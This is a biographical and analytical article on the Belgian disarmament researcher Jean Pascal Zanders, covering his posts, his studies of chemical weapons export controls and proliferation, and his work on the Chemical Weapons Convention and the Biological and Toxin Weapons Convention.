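# Jean Pascal Zanders: a career in chemical and biological disarmament

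## Who is Jean Pascal Zanders, and how did he come to study chemical weapons?

Jean Pascal Zanders is a Belgian researcher who works on chemical and biological weapons and on the treaties that ban them. He has published on the subject since 1986, in English, Dutch and French. Today he works for himself through The Trench, his own website and consultancy. The Trench's *Biography* and the notes in his early publications give these main posts:

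- 1989 to 1996: researcher at the Centre for Polemology (peace research) of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, or VUB, the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels
- October 1996 to August 2003: at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as leader of its Chemical and Biological Warfare Project
- April 2003 to May 2008: director of the BioWeapons Prevention Project in Geneva
- June 2008 to May 2013: senior research fellow at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) in Paris
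- since 2013: independent researcher and consultant

Since 2009 he has also attended treaty meetings as an expert with the Belgian and EU delegations. From 2016 to 2021 he served on the education board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and he chaired the board until 2019.

The exact months, the delegation work, the board membership and his first two degrees come from his own page. Other sources support the posts themselves. A SIPRI staff note names him as leader of its project and mentions his earlier job in Brussels. *Jean-Pascal Zanders* (2013), an entry by Pugwash, the international network of scientists who meet on disarmament, lists the Stockholm, Geneva and Paris posts without dates, though he may well have supplied the text. Publications from the time also support the Brussels years.

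### Three agreements

Most of his work concerns three agreements. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, in force since 1928, forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*, by the British scientists' association SGR, points out that the protocol does not forbid states to make or store them. The protocol also binds its parties only towards one another, and many governments reserved the right to answer gas with gas when they joined. This left little more than a promise not to use gas first.

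The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), in force since 1975, goes further. It bans its parties from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as the weapons to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore hold anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, does the same for toxic chemicals and also requires its parties to destroy any stocks they have. Zanders calls both disarmament treaties because they ban possession of the weapons entirely.

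In The Trench's *Confidence in disarmament*, a talk for a French disarmament group, Zanders put the CWC at about 180 pages and the BTWC at five, and attributed the difference to verification. The OPCW routinely inspects chemical plants, and by July 2023 states had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons under its supervision. Parties to the BTWC have only confidence-building measures, which are yearly forms about their own facilities and activities. Nobody independently checks the forms, and a state that sends none faces no legal penalty.

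The gap goes back to the negotiations. Around 1970 governments began to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones because a quick agreement looked possible. The United States had just renounced its biological programme, and few officers thought germs made a useful weapon. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, but a ban without inspections seemed better than none, though France at first refused to sign because inspections were missing. More was at stake with chemical weapons, since the two superpowers held large stocks and Iraq used gas against Iran through much of the 1980s. Governments therefore wanted a way to check on each other before they disarmed. Those talks lasted about two decades, and inspections became negotiable only when the Soviet Union accepted them in the late 1980s.

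### From linguistics to the Rabta affair

Zanders took his first degree, in Germanic philology and linguistics, at the VUB in 1980. He began working on chemical warfare in 1986 and became a research fellow on the subject in 1989, according to the contributor's note in Zanders and Remacle (1991), *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, a volume he co-edited. He had no degree in political science until 1992, when he completed a master's at the VUB, followed by a doctorate in the same subject in 1996.

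The notes don't include his motive, but chemical weapons were in the news in Belgium in 1986. NATO was arguing over new American binary munitions, shells that keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing. In February, a Belgian newspaper revealed that the local subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum had delivered 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a key ingredient of mustard gas, to Iraq in 1983. The sale was legal because Belgium had no controls on such chemicals at the time, and the company stopped deliveries in 1984 when it learned that Iraq was using mustard gas. When a Belgian member of the European Parliament asked about export controls, the economics minister answered that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the control list, although thiodiglycol had been on it since 1984.

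That story comes from Zanders (1990), *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, his study of a much larger scandal. In January 1989, days before a conference in Paris at which nearly all governments were to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, the United States made public its charge that West German companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Libya said the plant made medicines. Zanders pieced together the supply chain from Belgian, German and American press reports of early 1989, so that part of the study is only as reliable as those reports. He had better sources for the chapters on export law, chiefly a Belgian parliamentary inquiry and a German government report.

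The central company was Imhausen-Chemie, a small West German firm in financial trouble. It used the name Pharma 150 for two projects, Rabta and a real factory on an industrial estate in Hong Kong that served as cover. Suppliers could therefore believe, or later claim, that their equipment was going to a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. The state-owned builder Salzgitter Industriebau at first denied having drawn up the plans for Rabta and admitted only to pipes and electrical equipment, but it later emerged that the company had met Imhausen several times about construction in Libya. Imhausen's orders came from the engineering firm of a businessman named Barbouti, and many of the firm's branches were only letter boxes.

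The Belgian link was Cross Link, an Antwerp trading company. Zanders reports that a ship left Hamburg with Hong Kong as its declared destination and loaded chemicals in Antwerp, and that the cargo is believed to have gone to Tripoli. Police arrested the company's owner in January 1989 on suspicion of fraud and forgery. They could not pursue him for the shipment because Belgium required a licence to export certain chemicals but not to carry them through the country.

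Belgian export controls had many other gaps. "Destination sea" was a valid entry on transit papers. Customs officers physically checked no more than 2% of shipments, and breaking an embargo was not in itself a crime. A conviction for arms trafficking did not disqualify anyone from getting a licence. Zanders also compared the government's confidential list of country categories with the manual that an Antwerp exporter had given him, and found Hong Kong in the manual alongside Austria, Sweden and Switzerland. No official he asked could tell him why. West Germany had stricter rules and far stronger customs powers, but a staff of about 80 had to judge some 80,000 licence applications a year under a law that required them to hinder trade as little as possible.

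International coordination did not make up for this either. The Australia Group, an informal group of industrial states, had agreed on a short list of chemicals to control and a longer one to watch, but each member applied the lists through its own laws. Zanders counted only one successful prosecution in all the member countries between 1984 and early 1990. The Dutch trader Melchemie was convicted and paid a fine of 100,000 guilders. He thought quiet diplomacy had done more. For example, American pressure led the Dutch government to block a pesticide plant for Iran.

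Zanders saw proliferation, the spread of a weapon or of the means to make it, as a flow of ingredients, equipment and expertise from industrial to industrialising countries. Nearly all of it had legitimate uses, which makes intent very hard to prove. West German intelligence had believed for more than five years that another Libyan site, Abu Kammash, was a chemical weapons plant, but withdrew the assessment in October 1988. Zanders wondered whether that embarrassment had made the West German government slow to act on Rabta.

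Zanders explained demand as well as supply. For demand, he borrowed from Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist and lawyer at the University of Sussex, who distinguished four pressures: the momentum of a country's own arms programme, allies' adoption of a weapon, the wish for a cheap deterrent, and an enemy's lack of protection. Two or more of these usually work together. The study also uses Perry Robinson's term "assimilation" for the way supply and demand come to match when a new weapon appears. Zanders would later build his own model on this idea. As a remedy, the study proposed a global treaty with intrusive inspections of the chemical industry, because export controls alone would not be enough.

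He also distrusted the CIA's claim at the time that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons, objecting that much of it rested on leaked intelligence that proved little. Poor Toulabi (2021) supported his doubts in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, which reviewed the record since 1945 and found that such estimates had routinely been far too high. Zanders commented on chapters of that thesis, so the two are not wholly independent. The Americans were right to suspect Libya, however, which agreed in 2003 to give up a chemical weapons programme.

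### The Brussels conferences

The Rabta study was a background paper for a conference on 16 March 1990, the second in a series that Zanders had started the year before with a meeting on Belgian policy. The VUB centre organised the 1990 conference with GRIP, a French-speaking peace research group in Brussels, and Zanders edited the proceedings with GRIP's Eric Remacle. The audience included diplomats from the Soviet Union, Israel and Iran as well as members of the Kurdish Institute, two years after Iraq had gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja.

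Perry Robinson spoke on what counts as possession of a chemical weapon, a definition that affects every count of the countries that have them. Peter Herby of the Quaker office at the United Nations described existing controls as "efforts to buy time" until a treaty came. A Dutch foreign ministry official pressed Zanders on whether his wish to restrict know-how would lead Belgium to bar foreign chemistry students. Zanders answered that he meant help such as a company sending engineers to build a weapons plant, and that ordinary exchanges should go on. But he also brought up Pakistani engineers who had trained at a Belgian nuclear centre, which suggests that ordinary exchanges are hard to separate from help with weapons.

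The third conference, on 29 and 30 November 1991, covered the war over Kuwait. Everyone had expected Iraq to use gas, but by official Western accounts it did not. The papers in Zanders (1995), *The 2nd Gulf War and the CBW Threat*, range from bomb and soil samples taken in Iraqi Kurdistan to gas masks in Israel and the American decision to authorise tear gas. Zanders's own paper examined the role of the chemical threat in Iraq's reasons for invading. The rector of the VUB told the meeting that chemical warfare drew little attention in Belgium, even though the first modern gas attack had taken place near Ypres in 1915. The rector also said the series was meant to bring young Belgian researchers together with established foreign ones. The proceedings took four years to appear. By then governments had signed the CWC, and Zanders noted in the preface that many of the policies announced after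 the war were being neglected.

### The lesson of 1925

After states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), Western governments wanted to keep their export controls from the 1980s but needed a new justification for them. In *The CWC in the Context of the 1925 Geneva Debates*, Zanders (1996) drew on the League of Nations conference that produced the Geneva Protocol to argue that such controls make sense only under a general ban.

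Zanders shows that the protocol grew out of a failed attempt to ban exports of poison gas. The United States proposed the ban in May 1925, when delegates met to regulate the arms trade, but it failed for three reasons. Hungary wanted every discovery about protection against gas made public, so that nobody would gain by using it, and France replied that rules on defence would concede that gas warfare might happen. Then the chemists whom the conference consulted testified unanimously that the materials had everyday industrial uses. Finally, countries without a chemical industry saw that an export ban would disarm them but not the producers. By June the delegates had concluded that they could not ban the trade without first banning use, so they wrote the protocol instead.

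In Zanders's view, the CWC answers each of these difficulties. Parties may equip themselves against gas and can ask for help if threatened with it. The treaty sorts chemicals into schedules by risk and requires states to report what they are for. Because no party may have the weapon, all parties can claim equal access to the chemicals. Only states outside the treaty face discrimination, which gives them a reason to join. If Western states continued to restrict exports to fellow parties through a separate group, they would bring back the inequality that defeated the American proposal in 1925.

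Western governments held that Article I, which forbids parties to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, outranks Article XI, which protects trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Zanders grants that the wording gives them some support, but he makes the strong practical objection that nobody had defined a "proliferator" and that it was unclear whether the OPCW or some major power would decide who was one. He is less convincing when he writes that the convention calls for the abolition of other export-control regimes. Article XI rules out only restrictions that are incompatible with the treaty's obligations, and the dispute was over whether the Australia Group's restrictions were incompatible. He was also writing before the treaty took effect, so his confidence in its inspections rested on prediction.

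The author's note to the article records that he had just completed his doctoral thesis, "Dynamics of Chemical Armament: Towards a Theory of Proliferation", on how and why states come to arm themselves with chemical weapons. Few people had tried to answer that question. Poor Toulabi writes that until the end of the 1970s the field consisted mostly of chemists, physicians and other scientists, who wrote about the weapons' effects and how to control them, but seldom about why governments wanted them.

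A footnote to the article repeats an observation from the thesis that, around the Persian Gulf, the conservative monarchies that relied on an outside power for their security had much less to do with chemical weapons than the revolutionary regimes that faced every threat alone. Zanders saw a similar pattern in Europe, where many states that had chemical programmes between the world wars gave them up and came to rely on a common defence in NATO. The Gulf comparison rests on a handful of states, and the monarchies differed from Iraq and Iran in many other ways. But on this account, the cause lies in a government's own security choices, which a list of controlled chemicals does not address.

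## What did he do at SIPRI between 1996 and 2003?

In October 1996 Zanders moved to Stockholm to lead SIPRI's Chemical and Biological Warfare Project, a small research group. He writes in a Pugwash report that the project evolved from a working group on biological warfare, which Pugwash set up in the 1960s after devoting much of an August 1959 conference to the subject. Poor Toulabi adds that Sweden founded SIPRI in 1966 to mark 150 years of Swedish peace, and that the new institute had the money and contacts to take over the group's research. The first big product of this research was a six-volume survey, *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971–75), meant for diplomats negotiating in Geneva.

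Under Zanders the project still worked largely for diplomats. Every year from 1997 to 2003 he wrote for the SIPRI Yearbook, usually with one or two colleagues, on the state of the treaties, the destruction of old stocks and new allegations. The project also published short fact sheets, including one on the CWC in April 1997, the month the treaty took effect, and others on the UN inspections in Iraq and the effect of biotechnology on the BTWC. Zanders edited SIPRI's book series on chemical and biological warfare and was the main author of an online course, which SIPRI produced with his old centre in Brussels and a network in Zurich. In 1998 he wrote a paper for an OPCW workshop in Sofia on the help that CWC parties can request if someone threatens them with chemical weapons.

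The staff was small and changed often. John Hart, an American, was a research assistant in 1996–97 and returned as a researcher in 2001, the year Frida Kuhlau joined. Jacqueline Simon, a Canadian researcher, later worked in the BTWC's secretariat.

Sometimes governments asked for the project's help directly. Late in 1996 the parties to the BTWC held their fourth review conference, a meeting normally held every five years to assess how the treaty is working. The treaty left the use of biological weapons in war to the Geneva Protocol, and Iran proposed adding "use" to the BTWC's title and Article I. Iran had seen other governments decline to formally condemn Iraq for its gas attacks.

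Representatives of several states then asked SIPRI for background. In December Zanders and Susanna Eckstein supplied a paper on how the negotiators of 1969 to 1972 had dealt with the question, which The Trench lists as *The Prohibition of 'Use' under the BTWC*. The history mattered because many parties had long held that a ban on possession already made biological warfare impossible, so the text needed no change. Many also feared that one amendment would invite others. Zanders (2001) describes the compromise in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*. The conference did not adopt Iran's amendment, but it accepted Iran's interpretation by stating in its final declaration that use "is effectively a violation of Article I".

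### The assimilation model

In Stockholm, Zanders also developed the theory of armament from his doctoral thesis. In *A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC*, Zanders (2004) explains that older theories were biased because they drew on weapons that had succeeded, mostly in the two superpowers, which seemed able to pay for anything. These theories explained little about poorer countries that want a weapon but fail to get it or decide against it.

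Zanders used "assimilation" for the process by which a new weapon becomes a normal part of a country's military doctrine. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, sets the process out roughly as follows:

1. A government or group decides to acquire a kind of weapon that it does not have. This counts as proliferation only if an actual armament programme follows.
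2. The proposal moves along two tracks. Political leaders decide on security policy and budgets, while military planners decide what the weapon is for and how it fits their doctrine. A decision on one track can help or block progress on the other.
3. On both tracks the proposal runs into thresholds, such as cost, technical problems, public opinion, environmental worries and treaty law.
4. Its promoters pay an "opportunity cost" to cross each threshold, in money or in political capital. They often have to settle for less than they wanted, so the finished weapon may differ a good deal from the original idea.
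5. The height of many thresholds depends on the "material base": territory, population, natural resources, education, science and industry. Leaders can rarely change these in the time they have. If something is missing they can try to develop it, import it or give up.
6. The programme ends if the total cost becomes too high or the leaders stop renewing their commitment. Zanders calls this deproliferation. Even a weapon that has entered the arsenal can drop out again if the pressures that put it there fade.

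The American binary munitions of the 1980s illustrate the fourth step. Their promoters accepted a less pure product because the design met safety, logistical and political objections. Iraq also developed what it called a binary weapon, but its government had less reason to worry about public objections, and its weapon took a different form.

The model places technology imports, which export controls try to stop, only at the fifth step, after a political decision and because of some shortage at home. Acquisition is therefore "neither easy, automatic nor inevitable", as Zanders put it in 2004. But the model offers no way to measure a threshold in advance, and almost any outcome can be explained afterwards by thresholds and costs. Zanders partly acknowledged this weakness by calling the model a heuristic device. It is more useful for organising the study of a known programme than for predicting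 the next one.

### Aum Shinrikyo and other terrorist groups

Zanders designed the model for states, but the 1999 article applies it to terrorists. On 20 March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500. After the attack, many analysts took it almost for granted that a group that wanted such weapons would obtain and use them.

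Zanders blamed this partly on the label "weapons of mass destruction", which makes chemical weapons seem as destructive as nuclear ones and nuclear terrorism seem as plausible as chemical terrorism. Governments also knew little about the groups, so they judged the threat by their own vulnerabilities, and any modern society has many.

Some of the thresholds that hold back a state hardly exist for a sect. Aum had no separate military establishment to win over, and its leaders did not share the norms of the society they wanted to overthrow. Other thresholds are much higher for a sect. A state can buy technology abroad and hire a specialist for a limited time, whereas an illegal group has to recruit the specialist and convince him of its cause, under the constant risk of a police raid.

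Aum was unusually well placed to overcome such problems. It was rich, partly because Japan exempted religious organisations from tax and new members signed over their property. It recruited young scientists from leading institutes. The authorities mostly left it alone, since memories of religious persecution before 1945 had made them reluctant to interfere with any faith.

Even so, its weapons programmes went badly, and Zanders traced much of the trouble to how the sect was run. Leaders chose support staff for loyalty rather than skill. The people who developed the weapons also planned and carried out the attacks, with no experience of doing so. The sect wanted to be self-sufficient in everything, so it set up its own production line for assault rifles, although it could probably have bought them in Russia, where it had a large following. It also pursued a laser gun, an earthquake machine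 and a nuclear device. All these projects competed for the same money and people, but the leadership could not drop the others in favour of gas, because it wanted to overthrow and replace the government, which gas alone could not do.

Zanders compared Aum with the Rajneesh cult, which gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning in 1984. The cult had a narrow goal, to keep voters at home during a county election. It chose modest means and stopped when it saw that the plan would not work. Both groups turned to indiscriminate attacks when the authorities threatened their existence.

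He concluded that another attack like the one in Tokyo was feasible but unlikely. Few groups could match Aum's resources, and only a tightly organised group with a uniform ideology seemed able to run a large programme in secret. He and four co-authors made the same argument in an appendix to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and control*, Zanders and Wahlberg's yearbook chapter for 2000. They called for preparation without panic, because a hoax can do as much harm as an attack in an anxious country.

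The argument relies heavily on one case. Zanders admitted that Aum might be unique, and he took most of his account of the sect from a single book by David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall. Aum's failures show that money and scientists are not enough, but they are weaker evidence of what a better-run group might do.

### Who counts as a proliferator?

In 2000 Zanders argued that most analysts did not define "proliferation" and so could not agree on when it had occurred. They might count a country once its industry could make biological weapons, once it did research on them, or only once it was producing them or had issued them to its troops. American lists varied accordingly. In 1997 the Defense Department named seven countries with biological weapons programmes, leaving out Egypt, Israel, Taiwan and South Korea, which an earlier American assessment had included. In 1999 American agencies spoke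 of up to twelve. Zanders added that analysts tend to accept evidence that fits their view of an enemy and discard the rest.

Zanders's own definition, which requires both a decision and a programme, is clearer but hard to apply, since governments hide both. He had a practical reason to insist on it, arguing in 2001 that a policy aimed at proliferation can never succeed, because even if one country gives up its weapons, others remain under suspicion and more countries may always join them. A disarmament treaty at least sets a standard that parties can meet.

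Two decades later Poor Toulabi drew on Zanders's historical work and came to a similar view of the process. He rejects the idea that chemical and biological weapons spread simply because the technology is available. He argues that governments start or end programmes because of a mix of domestic conflict, outside threats, and legal and moral constraints. Zanders's model follows decisions within one country, whereas Poor Toulabi compiled a record of programmes from 1946 to 2010 and compared countries.

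Other scholars are closer to the view that Zanders opposed. According to Poor Toulabi, some still see these weapons as a cheap and accessible substitute for nuclear ones, including Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang, who published a statistical study in 2014. He considers their data an example of threat inflation. The disagreement is therefore partly about which countries had programmes, which Zanders had said nobody could settle without a definition.

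### Why states join a ban

In Stockholm, Zanders worked on disarmament with Elisabeth French. In *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Zanders and French (1999) asked why some states cared so much about the CWC's promise of trade and technology while others ignored it. In a course he later taught in Geneva, *Armament and Disarmament in a Changing Security Environment*, he treated disarmament as an international process and armament as a domestic one.

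Their answer begins with "functional equivalence", which means that two rivals keep a weapon for the same purpose. They can then give it up more easily, because neither can gain much by having more of it. Around 1950 the United States wanted nerve gas to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks, while the Soviet Union wanted it for a different purpose. By the 1980s American chemical weapons served mainly to deter Soviet ones. The two governments could then treat chemical weapons as a separate problem, and they signed a memorandum on them in 1989. Even with equivalence, states that fear for their survival may refuse to disarm.

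This condition was missing in the Middle East. Egypt and other Arab states near Israel would not join the CWC while Israel stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel signed the CWC but did not ratify it. No promise of trade would change these positions. Most of the Gulf monarchies, which had outside protectors, joined despite the Arab League's calls to wait. Access to chemicals and technology was a real benefit to them. In much of Central Africa nobody feared a gas attack, so the treaty brought costs but little security, and Article XI was often the main reason to join.

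The locations of the states that had not signed the CWC broadly fitted this account. In May 1998 there were 17, not counting small island states. Eight were in the Middle East, as Zanders and French defined the region, and three were in southern Africa, where they blamed civil war and weak economic incentives more than any desire for chemical weapons.

The paper gave Zanders a stronger argument in the old dispute over the Australia Group. In 1996 he had called the group's restrictions on fellow treaty parties unequal. He and French could now add that the restrictions were self-defeating, because they removed the benefit that drew in states facing no chemical threat. Zanders and French also asked developing countries to be more open about their chemical activities than the treaty required.

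Their South Asian example is weaker than they suggested. India and Pakistan jointly renounced chemical weapons in 1992 and later ratified the CWC, which Zanders and French took as proof that such a pledge can prepare the way for a treaty. But in 1997 India admitted that it had secretly possessed chemical weapons, so its pledge was probably false when it signed. Pakistan ratified anyway. The pledge may have helped politically, but it did not reflect an actual balance between the two countries.

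### The failure of the BTWC protocol

The parties to the BTWC had meanwhile been trying to add verification measures to their treaty, as the CWC already had. In 1994 they set up an Ad Hoc Group to consider these measures, and in 1996 they agreed to speed up its work on a legally binding protocol. They hoped to have a text before the fifth review conference at the end of 2001. In 1999, Zanders and Wahlberg reported steady technical progress but strong American opposition to the proposed compliance mechanisms.

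In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. In the last hours of the review conference that December, it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting until November 2002. In the yearbook chapter for 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau list the main American objections: the protocol would not verify compliance effectively, would let proliferators claim to be in good standing, and would needlessly expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories.

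Zanders had just explained in writing why verification had run into trouble. A biotechnology company may depend on a single patent and wait years for a product, so an inspector who sees too much could ruin it. The chemical industry had accepted inspections more readily, partly because companies knew they had helped to spread chemical weapons. Western governments had also had a stronger reason to press their companies during the Cold War. By 2001 they no longer feared each other's laboratories, but their companies competed for the same markets. European firms would not accept inspections if American firms refused them. The CWC had already provided a precedent. Until early 2000, OPCW inspectors could not visit certain chemical plants in the United States, and the European Union complained that its companies were carrying an unfair share of the inspections.

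This explains the concern about business secrets better than it explains the rest of the American case, because competition between companies has little to do with secrecy in defence laboratories or the fear that a cheating state would hide behind the protocol.

Zanders and colleagues replied that the negotiators had meant the protocol to build confidence and make activities more visible, not to establish with high certainty whether a state was complying. They thereby conceded much of the first American objection. The two sides still disagreed about whether a weaker measure was worth having. The SIPRI researchers thought it was, and urged the parties to keep the group's mandate alive. They also wanted other governments to answer the American concerns with technical studies, since a treaty regime without the United States would be much less effective.

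When the conference resumed in 2002, it agreed only on annual meetings until the next review conference in 2006. Guthrie, Hart and colleagues write in the 2004 yearbook chapter that the first meeting, in 2003, dealt with national laws and the security of dangerous organisms. In late 2004 Zanders still saw little prospect of new talks on a protocol. He also pointed out that review conferences normally confirm that the ban covers the latest science, but after the failures of 2001 and 2002 the parties had not done so since 1996.

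### Iraq

Iraq raised the question of how to respond to a state that breaks the rules even with inspectors on the ground. After the 1991 war, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) tried to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons but could not finish the work. In another appendix to the 2000 yearbook chapter, Zanders, Maria Wahlberg and Milton Leitenberg criticised the Security Council because some members had put short-term interests ahead of enforcing its resolutions. Zanders also noted that the BTWC's parties had never used the treaty's procedures against Iraq, although the Council had made Iraq join in 1991.

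He returned to the problem in *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention: Lessons from and for Iraq*, a 51-page paper with Hart, Kuhlau and Richard Guthrie. The Trench's *Publications in 2003* dates it to October. As its title indicates, the paper looked for lessons that the treaty's parties could learn from Iraq and lessons for Iraq itself, which had not yet joined the CWC. By October Zanders had left for Geneva, and Guthrie had taken over the project in September.

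American and British forces had occupied Iraq that spring. Guthrie and colleagues reported that by the end of the year nobody had made public clear evidence that Iraq had prohibited weapons when it was attacked. A later American government report, which Poor Toulabi cites, concluded that Iraq had ended its programmes about a decade before the invasion. In 2001 Zanders had written that Iraq had violated the core of the BTWC since 1991, and he took its elaborate concealment as evidence of how much its leaders valued biological weapons. Iraq did hide a great deal from the inspectors, but this did not prove that a programme was still running. Zanders himself had warned in 2000 against interpreting ambiguous evidence to fit existing beliefs about an enemy.

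## What did he do in Geneva and Paris between 2003 and 2013?

In April 2003 Zanders became director of the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) in Geneva, which tried to monitor the BTWC from outside government. He held the post until May 2008, and continued to lead the SIPRI project until August 2003.

Eight organisations had launched the BWPP on 11 November 2002, the day the treaty's parties resumed the review conference suspended a year earlier. The founders included the Federation of American Scientists, the peace studies department at Bradford University, the Harvard Sussex Program and the Centre for Conflict Resolution in South Africa, according to the Acronym Institute's *BioWeapons Prevention Project Launched, November 11* (2002). Humanists International's *Bioweapons Prevention Project* (2006) describes them as "concerned at the failure of governments to act". After the protocol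 talks failed in 2001, the treaty was unlikely to get inspectors soon.

The founders wanted a worldwide network of civil-society groups to track what governments did to carry out the treaty, follow developments in industry and science, and publish the results. At the launch, the UN's head of disarmament, Jayantha Dhanapala, pointed out that campaigners already monitored the ban on landmines. Biological weapons are harder to monitor than mines, which injure people visibly, because a weapons laboratory may look much like one that makes vaccines.

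The BWPP had no right to enter laboratories, so it relied on public information and what officials would tell it. It released its first *BioWeapons Report* at the treaty's annual meeting in December 2004, when it had more than 30 partners, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *BioWeapons Prevention Project Releases First Edition of Its BioWeapons Report* (2004). Among other things, the BWPP counted which governments had submitted their confidence-building forms. It could rarely check whether the forms were accurate, because most governments kept them confidential.

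The project also held workshops in Johannesburg and Cape Town in 2004. Zanders and Nixdorff (2006) recall in *Enforcing non-proliferation* that officials responsible for the BTWC repeatedly complained at these workshops about lacking a full picture of the relevant companies and institutions in their own country. Some governments that send no forms may therefore not know what to put in them.

At a seminar in Pretoria in June 2003, reported in the Mail & Guardian's *'World co-operation on bio-weapons is failing'* (2003), Zanders said the OPCW still could not give emergency help after a chemical attack. He expected Russia and the United States to miss their deadlines for destroying their chemical weapons, which they later did. On biological weapons, he was more concerned about the effects of fear. He said governments that felt threatened were reluctant to work with others because they might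 reveal their own weak points. Some had started defensive programmes because they suspected others of offensive ones, and in a crisis these could "easily flip over into offensive programmes". He suggested that the African Union set up a central agency for warnings, and that governments stockpile medical equipment and hold cross-border exercises.

### The EU Joint Action

The Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva, one of the BWPP's founders, hosted the project until 2009. The best-documented part of its funding came from the European Union. In February 2006 EU governments adopted a Joint Action, a binding foreign-policy decision with its own budget, to support the BTWC. The Council of the European Union's *Wspólne działanie Rady 2006/184/WPZiB* (2006), the Polish version of the decision, gave the work to the Graduate Institute, to be done through the BWPP, and identified Zanders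 as its director.

The budget was €867,000 for 18 months, and it covered two projects:

- **More parties (€509,661).** The BWPP was to brief diplomats in Brussels, Geneva, The Hague and New York, and then hold five regional workshops for states outside the treaty. The invitation list for the Middle East included Egypt, Israel, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the other states on the lists were in Africa or the Pacific.
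- **Better national laws (€277,431).** Up to three experts at a time would visit a country for about five days to help it draft laws, including criminal penalties, and to advise on the physical protection of dangerous organisms.

The rest was for administration and a small reserve. The plan left out verification, although the EU still favoured it. Nguyen explains in *Europeans Seek to Strengthen BWC* that the Europeans chose small improvements because they had to work around American resistance. Two weeks before the decision, a State Department adviser had said the Bush administration would not return to talks on "any verification mechanism whatsoever".

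As part of the Joint Action, about 60 people met in Paris on 25 September 2006. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *Implementing the BTWC* (2006) records that the project's legal coordinator handed out forms for requesting help and a checklist of the treaty's obligations. One speaker said only 50 of the 132 states that reported to a UN committee had declared any laws on biological weapons. A Jordanian representative pointed out that laws might not be enough and that enforcement staff would also need training and equipment.

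The Joint Action's results are hard to measure. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/421/CFSP* (2012) lists seven new parties to the treaty since it began, but that doesn't show how many joined because of it. The same decision gives the Joint Action's end date as 26 August 2007, whereas according to Zanders's biography it ran until 2008. For the next round, the Council of the European Union (2008) gave the work and €1.4 million to the UN's disarmament office in Geneva instead of the BWPP. The EU has funded such work ever since, and UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention* gives the total as more than €14 million.

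### The paper for the 2006 review conference

While the Joint Action was under way, the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) commissioned Zanders to write a study for the BTWC's sixth review conference. The institute published the study in November 2006 as one of its Chaillot Papers. Kathryn Nixdorff, a microbiologist in Darmstadt, wrote the chapter on science, and Zanders wrote the other three.

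He started from the premise that the ban was strong, since no government openly admitted to having biological weapons, but that the treaty had almost no means of enforcing it. A party could complain to the UN Security Council, but none ever had, and any permanent member could veto an investigation. The UN secretary-general could investigate an alleged attack only with the consent of the government on whose territory it took place, and no such investigation had taken place since 1992.

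Zanders blamed many of the BTWC's other problems on its lack of an organisation like the OPCW. Nobody had the job of persuading states to join or helping them write laws. The CWC had gained 180 parties in nine years, and the BTWC only 155 in 31.

He also found an overlooked weakness in the earlier work on verification. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite pictures to on-site interviews, and judged 14 of them useful to some degree. They had started with separate lists for the development, production and stockpiling of weapons, but their chairman merged the lists. Zanders thought the merger might explain why the later draft protocol had detailed rules for civilian research but hardly any for aerosol work, open-air tests or stockpiles, which are much closer to an actual weapon.

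Most parties did not even send in their confidence-building forms. In the best year, 1996, 53 of 138 did. In 2003 it was 33 of 152, and in 2005 it was 45 of 155. Most Western states took part, but 82 of the 98 non-aligned parties sent nothing between 2000 and 2005. Zanders gave several reasons:

- Filling in the forms takes staff that poor countries lack, and the UN did not translate them, so few governments could read them all.
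- Some questions were unclear. For example, states disagreed on whether to count contractors among the staff of a defence laboratory.
- A distant country's laboratories matter little to most governments, which worry about their neighbours.
- False forms had no consequences. The Soviet Union and Russia declared purely defensive work, and South Africa left out its secret programme, Project Coast, but no party formally challenged them.

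The forms also did little to change governments' opinions of each other. Drawing on research by Marie Chevrier and Iris Hunger, Zanders argued that governments would disbelieve even an accurate form from a country they distrusted and forgive mistakes by one they trusted. If they neither trusted nor distrusted a country, an incomplete form could increase suspicion.

The growth of biodefence made this worse. American federal spending on preventing and defending against biological attack rose from $1.6 billion in 2001 to a requested $8 billion for 2007. Some of the work was secret and did not appear on the American forms. It included making new or modified agents in the laboratory to develop defences against them. Zanders feared that other states would take this for weapons work and cite it to justify similar programmes, though he did not claim that it broke the treaty.

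His aims for the conference were modest. He wanted the parties to complete their first full review since 1996, confirm what the treaty bans and agree on a work programme up to 2011. They could improve the forms and national laws first, and try to strengthen the treaty formally when the political climate was better. He thought a full international organisation was the best long-term answer but knew it was not on the agenda. In December 2006 the conference agreed on new annual meetings and a small support unit within the UN, which was close to what he had hoped for.

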